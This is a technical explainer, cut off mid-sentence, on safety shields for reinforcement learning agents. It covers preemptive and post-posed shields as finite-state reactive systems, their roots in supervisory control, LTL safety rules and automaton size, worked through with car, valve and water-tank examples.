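# Building a safety shield for a learning agent as a finite-state reactive system

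## What is a safety shield, and why put one around a learning agent?

A safety shield is a small finite-state machine that sits between a learning agent and its environment. At every step, it lets through only the actions that leave a given safety rule enforceable. The rule might be that a drone never hits a building, or that a water tank never runs dry. Engineers compute the shield from the rule and a rough model of the environment before training starts, and it stays in place during training and deployment. The agent can be anything from a lookup table to a deep neural network, because the shield's construction does not depend on how the agent learns.

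### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over time, the agent shifts towards actions that have led to high rewards. The reward doesn't show which action would have been right, so the agent has to try actions with unknown results (exploration) as well as use the best ones it has found (exploitation).

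The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, a tuple (S, s_I, A, P, R). S is the set of states, s_I the initial state and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives the reward for that step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid map, with wind from the southwest. In cell 4A, the action "north" takes the drone to cell 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it into cell 5B, where there is a building.

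A policy is a function the agent uses to choose actions. It maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

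A negative reward for crashing may not keep the drone off the building, because the agent maximizes its average return, and a faster route can make up for a small risk of a crash. Suppose a short route to a goal takes ten steps and ends in lava one time in fifty, while a safe route takes twenty steps. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The average return is (0.98 − 0.02) × 0.99¹⁰, about 0.87, for the short route and 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, for the safe one. An agent that has learned its task perfectly therefore takes the short route and falls into the lava about once in fifty trips. A penalty of 4 would make the safe route better, but the designer would have to know that beforehand, and the penalty needed depends on the length of the routes and the odds of a fall.

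Simply making the penalty for unsafe actions very large can hurt the agent's performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot on a nine-by-nine grid with walls and bombs. Without a shield, the robot never reached the maximum reward when unsafe actions carried large penalties, but it did without those penalties. It also reached the maximum with a shield.

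The problem is worse during training, because the agent is penalized only after the harm is done. An agent that knows nothing about lava learns about it by falling in, and since outcomes are random, one fall may not teach it much. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) tested this on a small grid called the "slippery cliff", where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.1, earns 1 at the goal and loses 1 in the lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents fell only a few times. They could still fall because their shields allowed any action whose risk of lava was at most a tolerated probability ν, set to 0.01 in some runs and 0.001 in others. In a second test, with an adversary that hunts the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to get away and kept getting caught.

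These experiments use toy worlds, with five runs per setting, and the experimenters build shielding software. But the main point hardly depends on statistics, because a reward signal doesn't forbid any action.

Lagrangian methods refine the penalty approach by tracking harm separately and adjusting the penalty for it during training to push the average harm below a limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess a number like the 4 in the example above. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) grant that such methods often work well in practice, but object that they cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time. This matters more when the agent trains on a real car or drone, where a crash can cause real damage, than in a simulator that can be restarted.

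### The car and the cliff

A shield that blocks only actions that lead directly to harm can act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when no detector could report anything abnormal.

In an invented example, the car moves along a strip of cells, and its speed is the number of cells it covers per step. In each step the agent either keeps the speed or brakes, and braking lowers the speed by one before the car moves. From speed 5, a full stop takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells.

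Now suppose 12 free cells remain before the edge. If the agent keeps its speed, the car ends the step with 7 free cells, and a check that looks only one step ahead allows this. But the car needs 10 cells to stop, so the fall is already certain. If the agent keeps its speed again, 2 cells remain, and the one-step check blocks an action for the first time. Braking is now too late, because even at speed 4 the car covers four cells in the next step.

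A shield has to block "keep speed" while 12 cells are still free. Braking there leaves 8 free cells at speed 4, and stopping from speed 4 takes only 6. With 15 free cells, the shield need not interfere, because keeping the speed leaves exactly the 10 cells needed to stop. Here, an action is safe if the agent can still avoid harm forever afterwards, whatever the environment does. Minimal interference means blocking an action only when allowing it could make a violation unavoidable.

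### Before the choice or after it

A shield can sit at either of two places in the loop between agent and environment. A preemptive shield (called a pre-shield in later papers) reads the current situation before the agent acts and gives it a set of safe actions to choose from. At 12 cells from the cliff, that set would contain only "brake".

A post-posed shield, or post-shield, acts after the agent has chosen from all its available actions. It passes a safe action on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe action. For example, if the agent chooses "keep speed" when that would be unsafe, the shield could send "brake" to the car instead.

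The preemptive shield leaves the final decision with the agent, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a trained agent whose policy no longer changes. The timing also affects the finite-state machine itself, since a preemptive shield must produce its output before the agent chooses an action.

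The word "shield" is now used more loosely than it once was. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for any run-time module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions, whether its basis is formal or empirical, although only formal shields come with a proof.

### Where the idea came from

Around 1980, control engineers had a mature theory for systems described by differential equations, such as industrial processes and spacecraft, but much less for factories, traffic or databases, which jump from one discrete state to another when an event occurs. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) supplied a theory for these. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) describes the system in this theory as a finite-state machine that generates strings of events. Some events are controllable, meaning that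 an outside agent can prevent them. A supervisor watches the string so far and disables some of the controllable events to keep the behaviour within a legal set.

A supervisor could often meet its specification by disabling every controllable event, so Ramadge and Wonham wanted one that forbids as little as possible. They showed that a unique least restrictive behaviour exists and that an algorithm can compute it. Reactions to the work ranged from indifference to hostility. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal they tried accepted the paper.

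Könighofer and colleagues now treat shielding as a form of supervisory control, with the learning agent as the lower-level controller. The preemptive shield fits this description best because it only disables actions. A post-posed shield fits less well because it also substitutes actions of its own, and Wonham and colleagues explain that the name "supervisor" was meant to distinguish a supervisor from a controller that forces actions.

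Computer security researchers studied run-time enforcement separately. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy, such as one that forbids sending messages after reading a file. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker used edit automata, monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf, so they can enforce some requirements beyond safety. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) describes this suppression as freezing, in which the monitor holds actions back and can insert them into the run later.

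None of these methods suits a circuit. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full, or that come from another company without source code. Such a design produces an output at every step, and other parts of the system use it immediately. If a monitor halts a traffic-light controller, the junction has no controller. If the monitor holds back an output until the rest of the run looks safe, drivers have no signal in the meantime, and if it inserts an extra step, the lights fall behind the traffic. Schneider had already encountered a version of this problem, since no monitor can enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds by stopping a program, because time keeps passing.

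So a hardware shield has to correct a wrong output immediately, without knowing the inputs to come. Traffic lights are in fact the main example that Bloem and colleagues use, at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Their shield enforces these rules:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

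A small truth table is enough to enforce the first two rules. The last rule depends on what the lights showed before, so the shield needs memory, which is why it is a machine with states. A shield that kept both roads on red forever would obey all three rules, but no traffic could cross the junction. Bloem and colleagues therefore require minimum interference as well as correctness, meaning that the shield changes the design's output only if necessary and as little as possible.

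Alshiekh and colleagues extended the shield to reinforcement learning in a paper posted in 2017 and published in 2018. (Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method that uses a theorem prover instead of the finite-state construction.) In addition to the safety rule, Alshiekh and colleagues needed an abstraction, which is a coarse finite model of the environment. The traffic-light shield needs no model of how cars behave because its rules concern only the controller's own outputs and a single input signal, whereas a rule about a cliff concerns how the environment responds to an action.

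### The model behind the guarantee

A monitor that may halt a program can rely on only what the program has done so far. A shield cannot halt a moving car, so it must still have a harmless action available at every step. Whether one will be available ten steps from now depends on the environment, which the shield can predict only from its model. Könighofer and colleagues therefore stress that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model".

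In the car's model, braking at 12 cells and speed 5 is safe. But if ice on the road makes every second press of the brake do nothing, the car goes over the edge within four steps, even though the shield has worked as designed. Perception errors can also cause failures, because a shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot make a vision system recognise the obstacle.

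Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the permissible actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to specify which actions are permissible in each state. The model has to allow for everything the real environment might do, but it can leave out rewards, exact probabilities, and any feature that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the address on the parcel in the drone's case.

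Designers need a source for even a crude model, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remark that designers seldom know the safety-relevant dynamics in practice. The agent could gather the data for the model itself, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is circular, because the agent has to explore to gather the data, and the shield is meant to make exploration safe.

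## How is the shield defined as a machine with two input alphabets?

Suppose the inlet valve of a water tank must keep every new setting for one more step, because constant switching wears it out. Whether the agent may close the valve now depends on whether the valve opened a moment ago, and the water level doesn't show that. A shield for this rule needs memory. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore define a shield as a finite-state reactive system, a machine that reads an input and gives an output at every step, and whose memory is the state it is in. They write it as a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ_I, Σ_O, δ, λ):

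- Q is a finite set of states. Each state stands for something about the past that still matters, such as "the valve has just opened".
- q₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- Σ_I is the input alphabet, meaning the set of all inputs that can arrive in one step. It is a product Σ_I = Σ_I¹ × Σ_I², so every input is a pair (x¹, x²). The superscripts are labels, not powers.
- Σ_O is the output alphabet, the set of all possible outputs.
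- δ: Q × Σ_I → Q is the transition function. It gives the next state from the current state and both parts of the input.
- λ: Q × Σ_I¹ → Σ_O is the output function. It gives the output from the current state and x¹ alone.

The machine maps the inputs (x₀¹, x₀²), (x₁¹, x₁²), … to the outputs λ(q₀, x₀¹), λ(q₁, x₁¹), …, where q_{i+1} = δ(q_i, (x_i¹, x_i²)). Since λ does not depend on x², the machine can produce each output before that step's x² arrives, so x¹ can be thought of as the early input and x² as the late input.

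### One time step

The shield doesn't receive the full state of the Markov decision process. An observer function f: S → L maps each state to a label in a finite set L, and the shield receives only the label. For the tank, f might map "37.2 litres at 61 degrees" to "normal". With a preemptive shield, one time step runs like this:

1. The environment is in state s_t, and the shield reads the label l_t = f(s_t).
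2. The shield outputs λ(q_t, l_t), the set of safe actions.
3. The agent picks an action a_t from this set, and the shield reads the choice.
4. The shield moves to q_{t+1} = δ(q_t, (l_t, a_t)), while the environment carries out a_t and moves to s_{t+1}.

The early input is a label (Σ_I¹ = L) and the late input is an action (Σ_I² = A). The output alphabet is Σ_O = 2^A, the set of all subsets of A. With the two actions "open" and "close", it has four members: {open, close}, {open}, {close} and the empty set ∅.

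This order of events is the reason for the split. If λ took the whole input, the shield would need the agent's action before it could output the set of allowed actions, while the agent would be waiting for that set before choosing. But δ must take the action as input, because after the output {open, close} the valve may be open or closed, and the shield's next state must reflect which.

In their lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan simplify the definition so that the output function takes the state, action and label together. But when they construct the shield later in the lecture, their output function takes only the state and the label.

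### A machine for the valve

Let A = {open, close} and L = {low, normal, high}. The action "open" means the valve is open during this step, so the agent can choose it even when the valve is already open. Four states are enough for the rule, plus an error state for when the rule is broken.

| State q | Situation | λ(q, l) | Next state after "open" | Next state after "close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
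| closed-free (start) | closed, free to switch | {open, close} | just-opened | closed-free |
| just-opened | opened in the last step | {open} | open-free | error |
| open-free | open, free to switch | {open, close} | open-free | just-closed |
| just-closed | closed in the last step | {close} | error | closed-free |
| error | rule broken | ∅ | error | error |

The rule doesn't depend on the water level, so the entries are the same for all three labels. The full tables have 5 × 3 = 15 entries for λ and 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 for δ.

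Here are five steps with an agent that fills the tank a little, stops, and then starts again:

| Step i | State q_i | Label | Safe actions | Agent's choice a_i | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed-free | low | {open, close} | open | just-opened |
| 1 | just-opened | low | {open} | open | open-free |
| 2 | open-free | normal | {open, close} | close | just-closed |
| 3 | just-closed | normal | {close} | close | closed-free |
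| 4 | closed-free | normal | {open, close} | open | just-opened |

At steps 1 and 3 the agent has only one action to pick from. At the other steps it can do what it likes.

The four states correspond to the four possible combinations of the last two valve settings. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study rules that limit discrete derivatives, such as the speed or acceleration of a car on a grid. They prove that a shield for a rule of order k has to store k past states, and that fewer are not enough in general. The valve rule is a limit on acceleration. If 1 means open, 0 means closed, and s_t now denotes the setting at step t, then the second difference s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2} equals 2 or −2 only when the valve switches and then immediately switches back, which is exactly what the rule forbids. So k is 2, and the two stored settings have four possible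 combinations.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' original tank example, the valve has to keep each setting for three steps. The automaton for that rule has six states besides the error state, because two of the eight combinations of the last three settings (open-closed-open and closed-open-closed) already break the rule.

### What shield, agent and environment can do together

The guarantees of a shield concern the sequences that all three parties can produce jointly. An infinite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… of states and actions of the Markov decision process is such a joint trace if there is a sequence of shield states q₀q₁… with, for every i,

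a_i ∈ λ(q_i, f(s_i)) and q_{i+1} = δ(q_i, f(s_i), a_i).

The condition on a_i means that the agent always took an action from the list. The condition on q_{i+1} means that the shield updated its memory with the label and the action that occurred. The environment must also be able to make each move, so P(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) has to be positive.

Because q₀ is fixed and δ is a function, only one sequence of shield states can fit a given history. Anyone with a log of the tank can replay it through the table and check that each action was on the shield's list. The five steps above pass this check. If the agent had closed the valve at step 1, the check would fail there, because "close" is not in {open}. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that can ignore the list.

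The condition does not depend on rewards or on how the agent picks from the list. The pair (s_i, q_i) can also serve as the state of a larger decision process, which matters for whether the agent still learns well.

### The post-posed version

With a post-posed shield, the label and the action are both available before the output. Alshiekh and colleagues fit it into the same tuple by changing the alphabets:

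| | Preemptive | Post-posed |
|---|---|---|
| Early input Σ_I¹ | L | L × A |
| Late input Σ_I² | A | one dummy letter |
| Output Σ_O | 2^A (a set of actions) | A (a single action) |

A late input with only one possible value carries no information, so here λ in effect reads everything.

In the valve example, if the agent chooses "close" in the state just-opened, the post-posed shield outputs "open" instead. The shield then moves to open-free, because its transition follows the action sent to the valve, not the one the agent proposed. If it followed the proposal, the shield would enter its error state even though the valve was fine.

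With two actions, there is only one possible replacement. With more than two, the definition uses an arbitrary but fixed safe action. Pranger and Könighofer let users of their software supply a function that picks the replacement, for example one that always chooses braking.

The published 2018 version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues states the condition for a joint trace with a post-posed shield as a_i = λ(q_i, (f(s_i), a_i)). Here a_i, which appears on both sides, is the action that the environment carried out. The equation holds exactly when the shield would let that action pass unchanged. A replacement action chosen by the shield also satisfies it, since a safe action needs no further correction.

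The actions that a post-posed shield leaves unchanged define a preemptive shield: λ_pre(q, l) = {a ∈ A : λ_post(q, (l, a)) = a}. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes conversions in both directions for agents that choose probabilities over actions. A preemptive shield becomes post-posed by passing on any choice from the permitted set and replacing every other choice with a safe one. The designer has to specify the replacements, because the permitted set doesn't determine which safe choice should replace an unsafe one.

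### Between Mealy and Moore

The two standard machines with outputs in automata theory are the Mealy machine, whose output depends on its state and current input, and the Moore machine, whose output depends on its state alone. The 2018 paper gives a small example of a Mealy machine, an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. When idle, the arbiter can grant a client's request in the same step. A Moore machine would have to record the request in its state first and grant it one step later.

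A machine with a split input alphabet is a Mealy machine if the late input has only one letter, and a Moore machine if the early input has only one letter. A post-posed shield is therefore a Mealy machine. The 2018 version treats only post-posed shields, so it drops the split and uses the ordinary Mealy definition, as does *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). A preemptive shield is between a Mealy and a Moore machine, because its output depends on the label but not the action.

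Strictly speaking, a preemptive shield could be a Moore machine as well. The designer can store the current label in the state, so that the new states are pairs (q, l) with output λ(q, l). After action a and next label l′, the machine moves from (q, l) to (δ(q, (l, a)), l′). This produces the same lists of actions at the same moments, but may need |L| times as many states. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, take roughly this route. They define a preemptive shield as a Mealy machine whose output must be the same for every current input, which makes it a Moore machine in all but name. In their model the agent moves first and the environment answers, so the shield's state already contains the latest answer when the next list is due. (Readers who compare the papers should note that their Σ¹ holds the agent's actions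 and their Σ² the environment's, the reverse of the order here.)

Splitting the input into two alphabets reduces the number of states the shield needs and makes the order of events visible in the definition, but it doesn't let the shield enforce more rules.

Alshiekh and colleagues credit the split to Sohail and Somenzi (2012), though they mistakenly write "Saqib and Somenzi", using the first author's given name. In *Safety first*, Sohail and Somenzi aimed to compute whole controllers from temporal-logic specifications by solving a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the environment discloses one letter, the controller responds with an output, and the environment then chooses a second letter. If the environment discloses nothing before the output, the controller has to be a Moore machine. Sohail and Somenzi found this too restrictive and wanted controllers whose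 outputs can depend on some inputs but not on others.

A preemptive shield fits this scheme if the label is the disclosed letter, the list of safe actions is the controller's output, and the agent's choice is the hidden letter. This reading, which seems right to me, puts the learning agent on the environment's side. In the proof, this means that the shield has to work for every choice the agent might make from the list, just as it has to work for every label the environment might produce.

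The same division still appears in recent work. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define the map that gives the permitted choices as a function of only an observation and the state of a monitor. The monitor's transition function also takes an "auxiliary action", which comes with the agent's choice and sets how much risk remains available for later.

### The hardware shield of 2015

Bloem and colleagues did not need to split the input alphabet, because their shield acts only after the hardware design has produced its output. If the design reads inputs from Σ_I and produces outputs from Σ_O, the shield reads pairs from Σ_I × Σ_O and produces a corrected output from Σ_O. The shield must be a Mealy machine, since a Moore machine would correct a wrong output one step late.

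For their traffic lights, the shield reads three bits. The bit p is 1 if an emergency vehicle is approaching, and h and f are 1 if the design gives green to the highway and the farm road. For the two rules that need no memory, on double green and on emergency vehicles, two formulas are enough:

h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f.

If the design turns both lights green, the highway keeps its green and the farm road gets red. All permitted outputs pass through unchanged.

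A post-posed shield has the same form, with the label replacing the design's input and the agent's action replacing the design's output. But the two shields differ in what they track after a correction. Suppose the farm road has green and the design now outputs green for both roads. The permitted outputs are red for both roads or green for the farm road only. The hardware shield sends one of these to the lights but tracks both as possible intended outputs, and it uses the design's later outputs to narrow them down. This helps it evaluate the design's next outputs fairly, since the design continues from its own internal state. The post-posed shield for a learning agent makes no such guesses and follows the action that the environment carried out.

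### An answer to every input, but perhaps an empty one

Alshiekh and colleagues define δ and λ as complete functions, meaning they have a value for every combination of state and input, even for inputs that should never occur. If a bug makes the agent close the valve in the state just-opened, the table gives error as the next state, and the machine continues reading inputs.

Waga and colleagues instead use partial functions, which omit the cases the environment cannot produce. Their model of the tank has a state for every level from 0 to 100 litres. For the action "open" it has transitions only for an inflow of 1 or 2 litres, and for "close" only for an inflow of 0. A complete function can hold the same information if it maps each omitted case to an error state.

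A complete λ can still leave the agent with no permitted action, because the empty set is a member of 2^A. The valve table returns the empty set in its error state, which is harmless as long as the agent takes only permitted actions, because the machine then never reaches that state. A second rule can create a worse case. Suppose the valve must also be closed whenever the label is "high", and the shield simply removes "open" from the permitted actions at that label. If the agent opens the valve and the level rises to "high" in the next step, the first rule permits only "open" and the second only "close", so λ(just-opened, high) = ∅. The valve has to be either open or closed, and either position breaks a rule.

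A post-posed shield outputs a single action, so it cannot return an empty set. When no safe action exists, λ is undefined, because its definition requires a safe replacement.

The solution is for the shield to intervene earlier and forbid opening the valve while the tank still has room. Solving a game determines when it must do so. Any method also needs a separate proof that the list never becomes empty, because the requirement that every joint trace obeys the safety rule doesn't guarantee this. A shield that returns ∅ at every step has no joint traces, so it meets the requirement trivially.

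Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also require the shield to always offer at least one action, and they argue separately that it does. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise prove that their shield is "nonblocking" before they prove that it is safe. Cano and colleagues include the requirement in their definition of a winning strategy, which must permit at least one action after every history that it allows. Pranger and Könighofer, whose shields tolerate some risk, handle the lack of acceptable actions at run time. They call a state "dangerous" if none of its actions meets the risk limit. In such a state, their shield falls back on the least unsafe actions, so the agent can keep moving, but at a higher risk than the user had set.

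## How do a safety rule and an environment become automata?

A shield that stops the agent from opening the valve while the tank still has room needs two inputs, an exact account of what breaks the rule and a model of how fast the water can rise. Both have to be deterministic automata, machines that read a trace step by step and always have exactly one next state. Both automata read the same trace, in which each step is a pair (l, a) of a label and an action.

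### Rules in temporal logic

Engineers usually write a rule as a formula first and let a program translate it. The usual language is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its smallest parts are propositions such as "open" or "level > 0", which are true or false at each step. The ordinary connectives combine them: ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". Four operators add time:

| Operator | Holds at step i if | Example |
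|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at step i + 1 | X close: the valve is closed in the next step |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at step i and every later step | G (level > 0): the tank never runs dry |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at step i or some later step | F full: the tank is full at some point |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ at every step from i to j − 1 | ¬heating U water: the heater stays off until there is water |

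A formula is true of a whole trace if it holds at step 0. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take only X and U as basic and define F and G from them. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, because φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never holds.

Formulas can nest operators, as in G(r ∨ X g), an example that Alshiekh and colleagues build from the inside out. Suppose r means that a main pump is running and g that a backup pump is running. Then r ∨ X g means that the main pump runs now or the backup pump runs in the next step, and G requires this at every step. So whenever the main pump is off, the backup pump has to run one step later.

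### Bad prefixes

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010; first appeared in 1999) defines safety through bad prefixes. A bad prefix is a finite trace that breaks the rule however it continues. A rule is a safety property if every infinite trace that breaks it starts with a bad prefix. If every valve setting has to last three steps, then "closed, open, closed" is a bad prefix, because the valve was open for only one step and nothing later can change that.

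No finite trace can violate a rule that only requires something to happen eventually, so such a rule is a liveness property rather than a safety property. *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Lampert, 2006) gives the example G(req → F ack), which requires an acknowledgement at some point after every request. If none has arrived after a thousand steps, it may still arrive in the next one.

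Some rules combine safety and liveness requirements. The rule "¬heating U water" fails in finite time if the heater comes on before there is water. It also fails if water never comes, but no finite trace can show that. A designer can keep the ban on heating before there is water as a safety rule and use the reward for the requirement that water eventually comes.

A time limit turns liveness into safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the example that every request must get an answer within five time units. In LTL this is

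G(req → (ack ∨ X ack ∨ XX ack ∨ XXX ack ∨ XXXX ack ∨ XXXXX ack)),

and a request followed by five steps of silence is now a bad prefix. The new rule is stricter, since an answer after six steps breaks it. It also needs memory, because the automaton has to count. For another of their examples, a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes, the automaton needs about 1,800 states if a step lasts one second.

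A shield can also help with a goal that has no time limit. If a drone should eventually reach its destination, the shield can stop it from draining its battery on the way. This keeps the goal reachable, but the agent still has to reach it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent that sometimes tries random actions would eventually do so.

Many safety formulas are easy to recognise by their syntax. According to Kupferman and Vardi, who credit the result to Sistla, a formula is a safety property if its only temporal operators are G and X and "not" appears only directly before propositions. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms may take time exponential in the formula's length.

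### From formula to automaton

The specification automaton is a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F). Q is its finite set of states, q₀ the initial state and Σ = L × A its alphabet. The transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q gives the next state, and F ⊆ Q is the set of safe states. (This F is not the operator "eventually".) A trace obeys the rule if the automaton never leaves F while reading it. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) also require that the automaton never return to F after leaving it, so that a violation is permanent. The meaning of F varies between papers. The automaton of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accepts the bad prefixes, so their F contains the states to avoid.

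For the two pumps, the automaton has to remember only whether the backup pump is due:

| State | Main pump on (r) | Main pump off (¬r) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing due (start) | nothing due | backup due |
| backup due, and it runs (g) | nothing due | backup due |
| backup due, and it doesn't run (¬g) | error | error |

The last two rows belong to the same state, so the automaton has two safe states and an error state.

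A program needs a method that works for every formula. Könighofer, in *Model Checking for LTL*, a 2025 lecture, explains a classic one by Vardi and Wolper:

1. List all parts of the formula that are formulas themselves, together with their negations.
2. Form every consistent set that contains, for each listed formula, either the formula or its negation. These sets become the states. Each one is a guess about which parts of the formula are true from this step on. For ¬h U c, the parts h, c and the whole formula can each be true or false, which gives 2³ = 8 sets.
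3. Connect two states if their guesses fit together. If X φ is in the current set, φ has to be in the next one. If φ U ψ is in the current set, then either ψ is in it too, or φ is in it and φ U ψ is in the next set.

An extra condition on infinite runs makes sure that an "until" formula doesn't put off its second part forever.

The result is nondeterministic, because several guesses may fit the same input. Kupferman and Vardi remove the guessing with a subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is a set of guesses that are still compatible with the trace so far. Once no guess in the set can lead to an accepted infinite trace, the trace so far is a bad prefix and the automaton is in error.

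### How large the automaton can get

Each of the two stages can make the automaton exponentially larger. A formula of length n can give about 2ⁿ guesses, and 2ⁿ guesses have 2^(2ⁿ) subsets. Kupferman and Vardi proved that no translation avoids this doubly exponential growth in the worst case.

Their proof uses a rule about a log of n-bit codes that may be followed by a marker. The n symbols after the first marker must form a code that isn't already in the log. When the marker appears, the state of a deterministic automaton must record exactly which codes the log contains, because two logs with different sets of codes always differ in which next codes they allow. There are 2ⁿ codes, so the automaton needs a different state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. That is about 4.3 billion states for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. The formula's length m grows only with the square of n,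 so the lower bound in terms of m is 2^(2^Ω(√m)), where Ω(√m) means "at least a constant times √m". *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) reports a later, sharper bound of 2^(2^Ω(m)) for LTL as a whole.

Kupferman and Vardi's bound holds even for nondeterministic automata, as long as they have to recognise every bad prefix. For example, if the log already contains all 2ⁿ codes, the marker alone completes a bad prefix, although the forbidden repetition hasn't happened yet. Kupferman and Lampert later showed that a single exponential is enough if the automaton only has to detect each violation at some point. A shield could still work with late detection, because solving the game finds the states from which a violation can't be prevented. But this smaller automaton is nondeterministic, and making it deterministic can reintroduce the second exponential.

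Rules for shields rarely require the automaton to remember a whole collection, the way the rule about codes does. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many specifications of interest have the form G φ, where φ contains no temporal operators. "Never collide" is one of them. Its automaton has one safe state and an error state, because the past doesn't matter as long as no collision has happened. The rule about answers within five steps needs six safe states, one for "no open request" and five for the age of the oldest open request. A limit of k steps needs k + 1 safe states. In all these cases the automaton only has to remember one number or a short stretch of the past.

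Kupferman and Vardi also describe needlessly complicated formulas, such as G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X¬q)). Since X q ∧ X¬q can never be true, the formula means the same as G p. They don't expect to see such formulas often in practice.

The number of rules can be more of a problem. Hsain and Almuhammadi combine several rules by running the rules' automata side by side, which they call a synchronous product. Each state of the product consists of one state from each automaton, so the state counts multiply. Ten rules with six safe states each could give 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) combinations, though many may never occur.

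### The rule for the water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres, with one step per second. Their rule has four parts, joined by "and":

| Part of the formula | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | running dry |
| G(level < 100) | overflowing |
| G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) | reopening the valve less than three seconds after closing it |
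| G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | closing the valve again less than three seconds after opening it |

In the third part, "open ∧ X close" means that the valve switches from open now to closed in the next step. It must then stay closed for two more steps. The whole formula is a safety property by the test above, because "if A then B" is the same as "not A, or B" and the only temporal operators are G and X.

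The first two parts need one safe state each. The third needs four, which stand for "open", "closed for one step", "closed for two steps" and "closed and free to switch". The fourth also needs four, with open and closed swapped. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, but if the valve starts closed and free to switch, only six occur, one for each permitted sequence of the last three settings.

To check the first two parts, the automaton only needs to distinguish levels below 1 litre, between 1 and 99 litres, and above 99 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore use these three ranges as the label set for the specification.

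### A model of what the environment can do

The specification automaton doesn't encode the fact that water takes time to rise. Nor does it show that the car in the cliff example is certain to fall at speed 5 with 7 free cells ahead. The car's trace so far isn't a bad prefix of "the car never goes over the edge", because the formula allows the car to stop dead in the next step, and only a model of how the car brakes rules that out.

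Alshiekh and colleagues describe the environment with a second automaton, the abstraction automaton (Q_M, q₀,M, Σ, δ_M, F_M). It reads labels and actions like the specification automaton, which leaves its safe states F when the trace breaks the rule. The abstraction automaton leaves its safe states F_M when the environment does something the model excluded.

In the tank, the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open and 0 while it is closed. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second, depending on hot water use. So the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per step when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per step when it is closed.

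Suppose the label is the tank's level rounded down to whole litres. After the pair (50, open), the abstraction automaton accepts 50, 51 or 52 as the next label. If the next label is 53, the automaton moves to its error state, because no tank that fits the description can fill that fast. After (50, close), it accepts 49 or 50.

The abstraction is sound if this never happens with the real environment. To state the condition exactly, take any infinite sequence s₀a₀s₁a₁… that the Markov decision process can produce, so that P(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) > 0 at every step. Let the automaton start in q₀,M and read the labels through the observer function f: S → L, so that

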